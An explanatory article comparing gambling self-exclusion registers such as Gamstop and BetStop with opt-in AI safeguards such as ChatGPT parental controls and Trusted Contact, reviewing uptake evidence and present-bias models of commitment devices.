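# Opt-in AI safeguards and the evidence from gambling self-exclusion

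## What gambling self-exclusion and opt-in AI safeguards are

Self-exclusion is a formal request by a gambler that gambling businesses refuse them service for a set period. Making the request is voluntary, but Carran (2025), in *Online Self-Exclusion*, describes self-exclusion as a binding agreement in which the player agrees to stay away and the operator agrees to keep them out. The gambling industry devised the arrangement, and many countries later made it a condition of holding a licence. Researchers have since had decades to study how many people sign up and what happens to them.

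AI companies have also begun to offer opt-in safeguards, which are protections that do nothing until the user, or someone acting for the user, switches them on. For example, a parent can link to a teenager's chatbot account and restrict it, and an adult can name a friend whom the company may alert in a crisis. Most of these features are less than two years old, so gambling self-exclusion has a much longer record. How far that record can inform the newer tools depends first on what each kind of tool does.

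### From one betting shop to a national register

Suppose a woman in Leeds bets in a shop near her office and on a bookmaker's website, and decides to stop. Under British rules, she can choose from three kinds of ban, which differ mainly in how many businesses must follow them.

The narrowest form of self-exclusion is a ban at one venue. The gambler asks the shop's staff to exclude her, and they take her signature and photo identification and enter her in a register. Provision 3.5.1 of the licence code from Britain's Gambling Commission requires staff to remove her from the premises if they find her gambling or trying to gamble. The Commission also expects the company to extend the ban to its other shops of the same type in her area. Enforcement depends on staff matching her face to a photograph.

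For her online account, she needs a ban with that operator. The Gambling Commission's *3.5.3* requires the bookmaker to refuse her bets, close her account and return the money in it. The regulator specifies that the bookmaker may not block her withdrawals while still taking her bets. It must also keep a record of her card numbers, point her to counselling, and take her name off its marketing lists within two days, though it may still send advertising to her whole district. These are licence conditions, so an operator that ignores them risks a fine, prosecution or the loss of its licence. But they bind only the bookmaker she asked, so she can open an account with a competitor the same evening.

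A national register closes that gap because all licensed operators in a country must check the same list. Britain's register for online gambling is Gamstop. It opened in 2018, and licensed online operators have had to take part since 2020, according to *Rethinking self-exclusion and its role in gambling harm reduction*, an article from IAGR, the international association of gambling regulators. The woman gives her personal details once, and Gamstop checks her identity and adds her to the register. Whenever someone tries to open or use an online gambling account, the operator checks the register and blocks them if they are on it. The law firm Harris Hagan reports that the regulator has since extended the duty to bookmakers that take bets by telephone, email or messaging apps such as WhatsApp.

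Her Gamstop Online registration does not cover the betting shop near her office. The Gambling Commission's *Free multi operator and national self-exclusion schemes* lists separate schemes for betting shops, casinos, bingo halls and arcades, each with its own sign-up process. Sweden's register, Spelpaus, instead covers licensed gambling both online and on premises. An exclusion's coverage is the share of available suppliers that it binds, and no register binds websites that operate without a licence.

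Gamstop lets her exclude herself for six months, one year, five years, or five years with automatic renewal. If she picks one year, she cannot cancel during that year. After the year ends, the exclusion stays in force until she asks Gamstop to remove it.

Bans with a single online operator should end in much the same way. The Gambling Commission's *3.5.4*, which sets out good practice and not licence conditions, recommends that the ban continue for at least seven years after the chosen term unless the customer acts to end it. To do so, she has to phone or appear in person, and then wait one day before she can bet. Registering again online does not count. Nobody assesses whether she is fit to return. The call and the day's wait are meant to make her consider the decision. For gambling on premises, the extra period after the chosen term is six months, according to the Gambling Commission.

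Almost all of these details differ in other countries. Carran found terms that run from 24 hours to a lifetime, though some "lifetime" bans end after five, seven or twelve years. Some places let the gambler revoke the ban early, and in others it expires automatically and the gambler can resume. Some states also allow third-party exclusion, in which an operator, a relative or an authority starts the ban, though some of these states require a court order. The consequences for a gambler who breaches a ban range from none to criminal liability. Results from one country's scheme may therefore not apply to another's, and applying them to chatbots requires even more caution.

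### Who counts as having a gambling problem

To judge whether self-exclusion reaches the right people, researchers usually identify them with the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), which Canadian researchers published in 2001. It has nine questions about the past twelve months. Some cover behaviour, such as betting more than one could afford to lose, returning another day to win back losses, or borrowing to gamble. Others cover consequences, such as stress, guilt, criticism from other people and money trouble in the household. Each answer scores from 0 ("never") to 3 ("almost always"), so totals range from 0 to 27.

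A score of 8 or more counts as problem gambling, and 3 to 7 as moderate risk. Quite different people can score 8. One might answer "sometimes" to eight of the nine questions, while another answers "almost always" to two, "most of the time" to a third and "never" to the rest. The index is a survey instrument, not a diagnosis, and it relies on people describing their gambling honestly. No measure of harmful chatbot use has the same standing, so the group at risk is harder to identify.

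### What the AI features do, and who can end them

OpenAI released parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025. Either a parent or a teenager can send the other an invitation, and their accounts are linked only if the other accepts. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI presented the controls as a way for families to set their own limits and acknowledged that someone who tries can get around the safeguards. The current rules are in OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. The parent can switch off features such as voice mode or image generation, and the teenager cannot switch them back on. The parent never sees conversations but may receive an alert when trained reviewers identify a serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating. Either can end the link at any time. If the teenager does, OpenAI tells the parent, who can no longer manage the settings or receive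 alerts.

Two of the settings apply at scheduled times. Quiet hours block ChatGPT altogether during times the parent chooses. Of all these features, they are the closest to a gambling ban, because the supplier refuses service. During study hours, the teenager can still use ChatGPT, but new chats open in study mode, in which ChatGPT guides the student with questions instead of simply giving the answer. Both settings are off by default. The parent sets quiet hours, while either a parent or a teenager can set study hours. OpenAI specifies that unlinking lifts a parent's block on the app's health feature. It gives no explicit rule for quiet hours, though the parent can't change them after unlinking.

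In gambling terms, a parent's quiet hours are a third-party exclusion that the excluded person must first agree to and can withdraw from.

The feature for adults is Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to release on 7 May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring then detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained people reviews the conversation, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes none of the chat. The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* states that contacts are notified if the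 user removes them. The feature is available only on personal accounts, not in the shared workspaces of companies and universities, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

Trusted Contact brings in another person without restricting what the user can do, so any protection it gives depends on what that person does next. None of the features described here lets adults lock themselves out of a chatbot for a fixed term, as the woman in Leeds can with online betting.

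Meta's equivalent is supervision, which is available for Facebook, Instagram and several other apps. Hutchinson (2026) reported in October that it now also covers the company's separate AI app (*Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). The rules resemble OpenAI's. According to Meta, parent and teenager must both agree to supervision, and either can end it, in which case the other receives a notice. A teenager who ends it has 24 hours to reverse the decision and cannot set up supervision with a different parent during that time (Meta, *Remove supervision*). In the AI app, a supervising parent can restrict the kinds of conversation the teenager has with the assistant and see the general topics of recent chats, but not the messages. In July 2026 Meta added an alert for parents when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats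 suggest suicide*, 2026).

Character.AI, an app for conversations with fictional characters, gives adults the least control. A teenager invites someone, who must prove they are an adult and can then see how much time the teenager spends in the app but cannot limit it. According to k-ID, the company that handles the linking, either of them can disconnect, and the adult is told if the teenager does. Originally, when the feature appeared in March 2025, a teenager needed the parent's confirmation to stop the reports, according to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025).

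Google instead blocks access by default for children under 13 with supervised accounts. According to the company, these children cannot use its chatbot, Gemini, until a parent turns it on, and the parent can turn it off again at any time.

### Opt-in, default-on and compulsory

Google's rule for under-13s is a default-on safeguard, which applies from the start but which someone can lift. A compulsory safeguard also applies from the start, but neither the user nor a parent can lift it. An opt-in tool protects only the people who turn it on in settings, whereas the other two kinds protect everyone the company correctly identifies as belonging to the group. Their weak point is the company's ability to recognise a teenager, rather than the family's willingness to act.

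ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, combines opt-in and default-on protections. OpenAI automatically places users in it if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists protections that apply without a parent's involvement, including stricter handling of self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content. Quiet hours and safety alerts require a linked parent. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* notes that many of the features most important for learning also depend on a parent linking the accounts and finding the right settings. A linked parent may be able to turn off the filter for sensitive content, but the other teen protections are compulsory.

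Companies also move safeguards from one category to another. In September 2025 OpenAI recommended parental controls as the most effective way to get a teenager into its age-appropriate settings, because it had not yet finished its system for predicting age. Within a year it was placing teenagers in those settings automatically. Meta went further with its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced a switch that would let parents turn off one-on-one chats with the characters. In January 2026 Meta instead suspended access for all teenagers while it developed new versions, and included users who claimed to be adults but whom it suspected of being younger. It called the pause temporary, but its *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* still lists the restriction for everyone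 under 18, with no option for a parent to lift it.

Gambling self-exclusion is opt-in for the gambler but compulsory for the operator. Gamblers who join a register such as Gamstop cannot leave until their term ends. People who link accounts at OpenAI, Meta or Character.AI also choose to join, but they can leave at any time.

### What these tools are for

All of these tools protect people from their own use of a product, and they depend on the user or someone close to the user wanting that protection. A person who means to use a chatbot to defraud or attack others has no reason to nominate a trusted contact, just as a match-fixer has no reason to join Gamstop. Companies therefore have to handle intentional misuse separately, with safeguards that do not require consent. The two problems overlap slightly. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents when it bans a teenager's account for violent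 activity, but only if the family had already linked their accounts and the teenager has not removed the link.

Among people who might want protection from gambling, researchers have studied uptake, the share of a stated group that has signed up for self-exclusion, and how those who enrol differ from those who do not. They have also studied breaches, in which enrolled people use a supplier that was supposed to refuse them. A gambler whom every licensed site turns away may also move to an unlicensed one, which researchers call displacement.

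The tool's protective value is the share of all harm in the at-risk group that it prevents. Suppose that one in ten people at risk enrol, that they would otherwise suffer as much harm on average as the rest, and that enrolling halves their harm. The protective value is then 5 per cent, even if the people who use the tool think highly of it.

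## How many people at risk sign up

Self-exclusion prevents harm only among people who enrol, so its value depends first on how many do. Published uptake figures range from 0.25 to 38 per cent, mostly because some studies measure uptake among all adults, some among all gamblers, and others only among people with a gambling problem.

### Surveys of the general population

Bijker, Booth and colleagues (2023), in *International Prevalence of Self-exclusion From Gambling*, combined fifteen surveys from Australia, Canada and the United States. They included only surveys conducted since 2010 and designed to represent the adult population. Nearly all used telephone interviews. Eleven had a question about using self-exclusion, and five had a question about knowing of it.

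| Group | People in the pooled surveys | Share who had self-excluded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 102,903 | 0.26% | 0.16–0.43% |
| Low-risk gamblers (PGSI 1–2) | 2,866 | 0.53% | 0.05–5.48% |
| Moderate-risk gamblers (PGSI 3–7) | 1,076 | 2.50% | 1.32–4.69% |
| Problem gamblers (PGSI 8 or more) | 354 | 15.20% | 11.00–19.39% |

Roughly one problem gambler in seven had self-excluded, compared with one adult in 400. Most adults have no reason to ban themselves from gambling, so a low figure for all adults is unsurprising. Across individual surveys, the share was also higher in groups at greater risk. In South Australia in 2018, 0.7 per cent of people who had gambled at a venue in the past year had asked a venue to exclude them. Among regular gamblers in New South Wales in 2011, the share was 4 per cent. In Massachusetts, where interviewers asked only people scoring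 5 or more on the PGSI, it was 24 per cent.

The row for problem gamblers matters most for judging protective value, but only five surveys contributed to it, and 15.2 per cent of 354 is about 54 people. The confidence interval accounts for the small sample, but not for any bias from missing people the interviewers never asked.

The estimates are probably too low because most of the surveys missed some people who had excluded themselves. Only one of the eleven, from Tasmania in 2017, asked every respondent about self-exclusion. In that survey, 1.1 per cent of adults had ever joined the state's scheme, about four times the pooled figure. In the other ten, interviewers asked only certain groups, usually people who had gambled in the past year or scored above some threshold. Bijker and colleagues acknowledge that someone who excluded herself two years ago and has not bet since would often go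 uncounted. She would also drop out of the problem-gambling group, because the PGSI covers only the past twelve months and she would now score zero. If self-exclusion helps people stop gambling, a survey of current problem gamblers will therefore miss many of the people it helped.

### Why online surveys give higher figures

Bijker and colleagues originally planned to include studies that used online panels, which are standing pools of people who have agreed to answer surveys. They dropped this plan after a British analysis found that panel studies gave estimates of gambling harm almost two to four times as high as other studies did. An average across both kinds of study would not have represented either.

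Six panel studies that would otherwise have qualified estimated uptake at 3 per cent of adults in Sweden, 2 per cent in Canada, and 5 to 6 per cent of people in the UK who had gambled in the past year. Sampling may not explain the whole difference, since Sweden has a single register for online and in-person gambling, which is easier to use than a separate ban at each venue. Bijker and colleagues suggest that panels may overestimate uptake and that telephone interviews may underestimate it.

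The highest figure comes from Britain. In the Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling*, 38 per cent of people who gamble online and scored 8 or more on the PGSI had signed up to Gamstop, compared with 15 per cent in the pooled surveys. Among all 1,007 people surveyed who gamble online, 9 per cent had signed up at some point, including 5 per cent in the past year.

The gap is partly due to who took part and which schemes they could join. Everyone in the British sample gambled online, which is what Gamstop covers. The pooled surveys included problem gamblers who mainly played slot machines in pubs and clubs, and most of the questions were about bans from venues. A British gambler can also block every licensed site with one form, whereas many older venue schemes required a separate visit to each venue. The British figure counts anyone who had ever joined, while most of the other surveys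 covered a single year. This difference may matter less, because Bijker and colleagues found no significant gap between past-year and lifetime figures.

The rest may come from the sample. The research company Yonder ran the survey online, and the Gambling Commission says it relies on people's own reports. Its results can be roughly checked against Gamstop's sign-ups, which peaked at 12,236 in a month (Gamstop, 2026), so no twelve months can have brought more than about 147,000. If 5 per cent of Britain's online gamblers had joined within a year, there could be at most about three million of them, and there are almost certainly more. Either Gamstop users were overrepresented in the survey or some respondents remembered an older registration as recent. The 38 per cent is therefore better read as a high estimate for online problem gamblers.

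### Why a register's count is not a rate

Register counts don't depend on people's memory, because the operator knows exactly how many people are on the list. Gamstop had 614,738 people on its list in July 2026. Australia's register, BetStop, covers licensed online and telephone betting. *BetStop* (2026), published by the country's communications regulator, ACMA, reports 65,430 registrations between the opening in August 2023 and 30 June 2026, with 40,160 exclusions still active. By the third anniversary, there had been more than 67,000 registrations, and more than 41,000 exclusions were active (Australian Government, 2026).

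Active GAMSTOP exclusions grew by about 17 per cent in a year, from about 525,000 in mid-2025 to 614,738 in mid-2026. SBC News' *GAMSTOP says UK public well aware of problem gambling risks* (2025) reported more than 600,000 registrations in mid-2025, but that figure included people who had since left, so comparing it with the 2026 total would understate the growth.

Longer bans also increase the number of names a register holds at any one time, even if monthly sign-ups are the same. More than half of the people on Gamstop chose five years, and they stay on the register after their term ends unless they ask to leave. On BetStop, 56 per cent of registrations were for two years or less, and some of those have already expired.

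*Understanding public awareness of BetStop in Australia*, by the government-run Australian Institute of Family Studies, estimates that about 5 million Australians bet and that 400,000 of them score 8 or more on the PGSI. BetStop then had about 30,000 active exclusions. Even if all of them belonged to problem gamblers, the register would have covered only 7.5 per cent of that group. The June 2026 count raises that maximum to 10 per cent.

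The true share is lower, because some people join for other reasons, such as stopping advertisements. In ACMA's *National Self-exclusion Register research* (2025), a survey of current and former registrants, 55 per cent scored as problem gamblers and 13 per cent had not bet online or by phone in the year before they joined. If 55 per cent holds for the whole register, BetStop currently covers between 5 and 6 per cent of Australia's problem gamblers who bet. This figure is rough, because only 3 per cent of the people invited answered the survey. It is still well below the 15 per cent in the pooled surveys, but most of those counted people who had excluded themselves from gambling venues, either in the past year or at any time. The BetStop figure counts bans from online and telephone betting that were in force on one day.

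The number of people on Gamstop's list isn't enough to work out a similar figure for uptake among people at risk in Britain. The Gambling Commission found that, of some 54 million adults, 2.4 per cent scored 8 or more in 2025, which is about 1.3 million people. Gamstop's list is nearly half that size. But in the surveys that Bijker and colleagues pooled, which were mostly Australian and done by telephone, only 0.4 to 1.4 per cent of adults were problem gamblers. If the true British share were 1 per cent, there would be more people on Gamstop's list than current problem gamblers in Britain. That is possible, since the list includes people who have stopped gambling and people who never had a serious problem.

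Local figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. Kingston upon Hull has the highest registration rate, at 2.8 per cent of residents, according to Gamstop. The Gamstop Group, the company behind the register, has put the national share at just over 1 per cent of adults. Hull may have more gambling harm than elsewhere and so need more help, or its gamblers may be quicker to act on harm, in which case it is already doing better than most places.

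### Knowing that the scheme exists

People can't join a register they have never heard of. Between August and October 2024, about a year after BetStop opened, AIFS surveyed a representative sample of 3,881 adults. Of those who had bet in the past year, 33.5 per cent knew of BetStop. Only slightly more of those who bet at least monthly knew of it (36 per cent), although they had presumably seen the most betting websites.

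Australian rules require betting companies to display BetStop prominently and link to it. When AIFS researchers inspected 39 sites and apps, they judged that 26 broke at least one of the rules, most often through missing links or text that was hard to read. They acknowledge that the rules are vague and that other inspectors might have judged differently. The regulator spent only A$452,500 on its own advertising in just under two years and had no dedicated funding for it, according to *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop* (Eccles, 2025). A law passed in 2026 allows the government to recover the cost of raising awareness from gambling companies.

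Awareness is higher among the people who most need the scheme. ACMA also commissioned a survey of 533 online gamblers who had never joined BetStop. A third had heard of it, though many of them knew no details. Among problem gamblers, half had heard of it. Bijker and colleagues pooled two Queensland surveys and found that 81 per cent of problem gamblers knew that people could ask a venue to ban them. That result comes from only 149 people, with a confidence interval of 58 to 93 per cent.

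Bijker and colleagues also give a much lower estimate, that only 11 per cent of all adults know about self-exclusion, but this is almost certainly too low. Interviewers in the five surveys asked 12,429 people whether they knew about it, and 5,187 of them (42 per cent) said yes. The 11 per cent comes from dividing those 5,187 by all 48,853 respondents, which counts everyone who wasn't asked as unaware. The 42 per cent is too high, because most of the surveys concentrated on regular gamblers. In Iowa, the only place where interviewers asked everyone, 24 per cent knew of the state's programme.

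In Britain, 39 per cent of adults had heard of Gamstop in March 2026, up from 29 per cent in December 2020, according to the *Talk Ban Stop Evaluation Report* (2026). TalkBanStop, which published the report, is a partnership of Gamstop, a helpline charity and a maker of blocking software. The figures come from an online panel and, according to the report, tend to be too high, partly because four of the five possible answers counted as having heard of the service. The rise is more reliable than the level because researchers asked the same questions each time.

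The surveys suggest that uptake would rise if everyone knew about self-exclusion, though most problem gamblers might still not enrol. ACMA's researchers asked people who had tried to cut down on gambling, or thought about it, why they had not self-excluded. Among the 37 problem gamblers in this group, 24 per cent had not known that they could, 27 per cent did not feel ready, and 19 per cent had lacked the time or forgotten. Only 38 per cent of people who joined BetStop did so as soon as they learned of it. After reading about the register, 41 per cent of problem gamblers who had never joined said they were likely to join within a year. People often do not act on such intentions, but these answers suggest that some demand is unmet.

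A deposit limit, a milder tool than self-exclusion, caps the money a customer can pay into a betting account, and on many sites it is optional. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (2024), a review of 55 studies, describes a trial in which Heirene and Gainsbury sent messages about limits to customers of Australian betting sites. Of those who received a message, 0.71 per cent set a limit, compared with 0.08 per cent of those who did not. The messages increased uptake roughly ninefold, but more than 99 per cent of the customers who received one still did not set a limit. In another study in the review, which covered almost 50,000 gamblers, 1.31 per cent had set one voluntarily.

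Those percentages describe customers in general, many of whom may not have needed a limit, so they are more comparable to the 0.26 per cent for all adults than to the 15 per cent for problem gamblers. But the review also found that uptake is low partly because many gamblers think such tools are for people who are already in trouble, and do not count themselves among them. Better publicity may not change that view.

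### Naming another person

BetStop has an optional feature similar to OpenAI's Trusted Contact. When people register, they can name a support person, and the register notifies that person of important events, such as when the ban is about to end. According to Eccles, about one in ten active users has named someone.

In ACMA's survey the share was 24 per cent, but one in ten is the better figure because it describes the register's users as a whole. The survey's higher figure is probably a result of who replied. Of the 12,876 people invited, all of whom had agreed to take part in research, 381 completed the survey. People willing to spend 15 minutes answering questions about their gambling may also be more willing to tell a friend about it.

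Only 62 per cent of respondents knew that they could name a support person, and most of those who knew decided against it. Of 119 people who knew and did not name anyone, 45 per cent considered their gambling a private matter, 34 per cent did not want to, and 30 per cent were too embarrassed to ask. One man considered naming his wife but decided she had enough to worry about. Among those who did name someone, 70 per cent found it helpful, while 42 per cent of the rest expected it to be. People presumably name a support person when they expect to benefit, so the higher figure does not show that everyone else would benefit as much.

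Each optional step leaves fewer people protected. If BetStop covers at most 10 per cent of Australia's problem gamblers who bet, and 10 per cent of its users name a support person, then at most about 1 per cent of that group has both a ban and a support person. This assumes that problem gamblers name someone about as often as other registrants do.

Trusted Contact requires only one of these steps, because a ChatGPT user can name a contact without giving anything up. Uptake could therefore be higher than on BetStop. But nine in ten people who join BetStop name nobody, even though they have already decided to do something about their gambling. Most ChatGPT users have made no such decision, and some may see no reason to prepare for a crisis they do not expect. Embarrassment could also affect the two schemes differently, because BetStop tells the support person about the exclusion straight away,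 whereas OpenAI's contact learns of a particular worry only from an alert.

### What to count for AI safeguards

The group that sign-ups are measured against matters as much for parental controls as for gambling. If OpenAI or Meta announced how many families had linked their accounts, the figure would be a count, like Gamstop's. Dividing it by the number of teenage users would give a rate comparable to the share of all adults who self-exclude, because most teenagers who use a chatbot are not in serious danger from it. That rate could be low even if most of the teenagers at risk were covered, or high even if few of them were, if the most careful families were the ones that linked.

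Estimating protective value would require knowing what share of at-risk teenagers have a linked parent. Without an accepted scale for measuring risk, a company could run its self-harm detection on a sample of all teenage accounts and report how many of the flagged accounts had a linked parent. The result would depend on the accuracy of the detection, just as the gambling figures depend on honest answers to the PGSI.

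The number of linked accounts would also be the wrong measure for some of the protections. A family can link accounts and never set quiet hours, which leaves the teenager free to use ChatGPT all night. The number to report for quiet hours is how many families have scheduled them and kept them on.

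## Who signs up, and why a block must be hard to undo

Most people who join a gambling self-exclusion register have been betting heavily, and many join within a day of first thinking about it. Their wish to stop can fade just as quickly. A ban therefore protects them only if it stays in place after that wish fades, which depends on how easily they can undo it.

### Who joins

Before they joined BetStop, 57 per cent of the people in ACMA's survey bet online or by phone every day or most days. Just over half spent A$500 or more in a typical week of gambling, and 83 per cent regularly used more than one betting site or app. A third had already excluded themselves directly with at least one gambling company in the previous year. Most had jobs, and 72 per cent lived in households with incomes of A$100,000 or more. The survey's low response rate makes these shares uncertain.

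Age is easier to establish because the register records it. According to ACMA, 46 per cent of the people who had joined BetStop by June 2026 were 30 or younger, and another 32 per cent were 31 to 40. In Britain, under-25s made up nearly a third of new Gamstop registrations in the first half of 2026. Registrations in that age group grew by 26 per cent in a year, compared with 16 per cent for all ages.

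Most people who self-exclude are men, but the share varies by register. Men made up 93 per cent of the BetStop sample, about 75 per cent of the people on Sweden's Spelpaus, and just over 70 per cent of new Gamstop registrations. The products each register covers probably explain much of the difference. BetStop covers betting on sports, races and other events, whereas the British and Swedish registers also cover online casinos. When the Swedish Gambling Authority (2023) asked which single form of gambling people would like to block, women were more likely than men to name online casino games and less likely to name betting or poker.

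### What pushes people to act, and what holds them back

The Swedish authority also used the Spelpaus website to ask people who had just excluded themselves why they had done so. Of the 5,835 who answered, 60 per cent gave trouble limiting their gambling as the main reason, 14 per cent wanted to stop gambling adverts, and only 3 per cent had joined mainly because someone close to them wanted it.

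Each person could give only one main reason, which makes family pressure look rarer than it is. For *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, Tjernberg, Helgesson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who had used Spelpaus. Ten said their gambling had badly affected people close to them, and some had made the decision together with their families. Others described a crisis, such as losing a job or gambling away a large win. One woman found that exclusion also stopped a relative with a severe gambling problem from betting through the family's accounts.

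A few people join to satisfy an institution. One Swedish interviewee had failed to get a debt settlement because he had not excluded himself for a full year, and he was thinking of doing so before reapplying. In ACMA's interviews, some Australians had joined before applying for a mortgage, partly so the bank would see no recent betting on their statements. People like these have a reason to enrol even if they do not want to stop gambling for good.

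In Sweden, 41 per cent of those who enrolled had considered it for a day or less, while about a fifth had thought about it for more than six months. In Australia, frequent gamblers were slower to join BetStop. Only 32 per cent of those who bet at least weekly joined as soon as they heard of it, compared with 58 per cent of those who had not bet online or by phone in the past year. When asked what had made joining difficult, 20 per cent of all registrants said they still wanted to gamble socially, and 17 per cent said they did not want to stop completely. These people joined despite their doubts, so such doubts may be more common among those who never joined.

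Many of ACMA's interviewees had signed up during a brief period when they felt ready, for example after a large loss or under pressure from a partner. Gamstop found a similar pattern during the 2026 World Cup, when registrations typically fell while England were playing and rose afterwards, especially on the next working day.

People who sign up quickly do not always choose a long ban. Among younger Gamstop users, 38 per cent choose the minimum of six months, compared with about a quarter of users of all ages. Gamstop sees this as a sign that young people are using the scheme preventively. They may have milder problems, but they may also underestimate how long they will need the ban. On BetStop, 38 per cent of registrants of all ages have chosen a lifetime ban. Half of those who chose a shorter one thought it would give them enough time to stop gambling. Another common reason was that a shorter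 ban would let them gamble again eventually.

### Why someone would block a choice they will later want

Self-exclusion is a commitment device, a restriction people place on their own later choices. Someone whose preferences never changed would have no use for one, because they could simply decide not to gamble. Economists explain the demand for such devices by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In the usual model, a person adds up the gains and losses of an action but multiplies everything in the future by a number called beta:

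value today = what happens today + beta × (everything that happens later)

A beta of 1 means no present bias. Suppose a man's beta is 0.6, and an evening of online betting gives him 10 units of pleasure today and 14 units of harm tomorrow, in lost money and regret.

- On the evening itself, betting is worth 10 − 0.6 × 14 = 10 − 8.4 = 1.6 to him, so he bets.
- A day earlier, both the pleasure and the cost are still in the future, so betting is worth 0.6 × (10 − 14) = −2.4. He would rather not bet, and he would accept up to 2.4 worth of effort to have the next evening's betting blocked.

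The bet and the man's beta are the same on both days. The only change is that the pleasure has become immediate.

Suppose he can lift his block at once with a phone call, and the call is a nuisance worth 1. When the evening comes, he calls and bets, because he still comes out 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 ahead. The same happens with any block whose removal is a nuisance of less than 1.6. A nuisance of 2 or 3 would stop him on a usual evening, but not when the temptation is strong enough. If he enjoys betting on a cup final more than usual, at 13, then betting is worth 13 − 8.4 = 4.6 to him that evening, and he will lift the block and bet.

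A delay works even if asking to lift the block takes no effort. If the block ends one day after he asks, asking tonight only lets him bet tomorrow. Tomorrow's bet is worth −2.4 to him today, so he does not ask. The delay also works for the cup final, since 0.6 × (13 − 14) is still negative. It fails only if the pleasure exceeds 14, but then betting would have seemed worthwhile in advance too, and he would not have wanted a block.

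Real urges can last longer than a day, which is a reason for a longer delay. Many British banks let customers block gambling payments on their cards. According to Gamstop, most of these banks wait 48 or 72 hours after a customer removes the block before allowing these payments again.

The timing of registrations also fits the model. During a match, a ban that starts immediately would block a bet the man wants to place. After the match, his next bet is in the future, so the same ban looks attractive.

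This simple model omits one benefit of self-exclusion. It can spare people the effort of resisting the urge to gamble, which is tiring even when they succeed. A man whom Tjernberg and colleagues interviewed explained that "you can relax because you have given away the control". The Swedish Gambling Authority refuses to lift exclusions early for a similar reason, arguing that people would keep reconsidering their decision if they could get out.

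### People who do not see the lapse coming

So far, the man has known a day ahead that he would give in. If he instead wrongly believes he has no present bias, he expects betting to be worth 10 − 14 = −4 to him the next evening, so he expects to stay away. A block seems pointless to him, and because even a short registration form is too much trouble, he never enrols. He then bets the next evening.

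A partial misjudgement can have the same result. In this example, he foresees his lapse only if he believes his beta is below 10/14, or about 0.71. If he believes it is 0.75 when it is really 0.6, he will not enrol.

Errors of this size are realistic. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) compared how often 1,248 members of an American gym expected to exercise with how often they did. It estimated an average beta of 0.55, while members behaved as if they believed it was 0.84. Someone with those two values would bet in the example but expect not to. The researchers also showed some members their past attendance and told them that people at this gym tended to overestimate their visits. That reduced the average belief to 0.78, which is still too high for the person in the example to enrol.

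Gamblers may know themselves better, especially after years of losses. Many people on BetStop were heavy bettors who had already tried to exclude themselves elsewhere, perhaps partly because repeated failure had taught them what to expect. If so, opt-in protection will tend to reach people after much of the harm has happened.

### What happens when researchers offer people commitment

The model implies that people who foresee their lapses will accept restrictions, and that the restrictions will change what they do. Economists have tested both predictions outside the laboratory.

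In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer customers a savings account that locked their money until they reached a date or amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered Filipino smokers an account to deposit their own money in for six months. Those who signed up then took a nicotine test, and if they failed, their money went to charity.

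In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and gave some of them an app for setting daily time limits on their phones. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases participants could not override the limit immediately. Carrera and colleagues had gym members choose between $80 outright and $80 only if they made at least 8, 12 or 16 visits in four weeks.

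| Experiment | Share who accepted | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Locked savings (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin) | 28% | Among everyone offered the account, savings grew by 81 percentage points more over a year than in the comparison group |
| Smoking deposit (Giné, Karlan and Zinman) | 11% | Among everyone offered the deposit, 3 percentage points more passed the nicotine test at six months |
| Phone limits (Allcott and colleagues) | 78% | Among everyone given the limits, use of six tempting apps fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) |
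| Gym contract (Carrera and colleagues) | 64% for 8 visits, 49% for 12, 32% for 16 | People randomly given the 12-visit contract made 3.5 more visits in four weeks |

In all four experiments, a substantial number of people chose to restrict themselves, and behaviour changed. Only 11 in 100 smokers accepted the deposit offer, which limited the gain to 3 extra quitters per 100 smokers offered it. If the deposit helped only those who signed up, about a quarter of them (3 in 11) quit because of it.

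The phone limits were much more popular, perhaps because they put no money at risk and people could adjust them for the next day. The 78 per cent figure covers participants who set limits that actually restricted them and kept using them until the final weeks. Brookings' *Digital addiction* reports 89 per cent, apparently for everyone who used the feature. But the participants had answered an advertisement for the study, and the study's surveys guided them through setting limits that matched the screen time they considered ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature alone would have had less effect. They also contrast their limits with the more flexible ones already on Apple and Android phones.

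A weak commitment can leave people worse off than no commitment. In another savings experiment, reported in John's *When Commitment Fails*, low-income customers chose both a savings plan and their own penalty for missing it. Bank savings rose substantially on average, but 55 per cent of the customers defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set their penalties too low. In the betting example, a fine of 1 is too low to stop the man, so he bets and pays the fine as well.

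### Why signing up does not prove that someone needs the restriction

Carrera and colleagues doubt that people who accept a commitment always do so to control themselves. They also offered gym members a contract that paid $80 only if the member made fewer than a set number of visits. Few people need help to avoid exercise, yet between 27 and 34 per cent accepted. In a later version of the paper, they report that about half of those who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer. A wish for self-control can hardly explain both choices. Some members probably misjudged what the contracts were worth, and others may have felt pressure to agree or assumed that researchers would only offer something useful.

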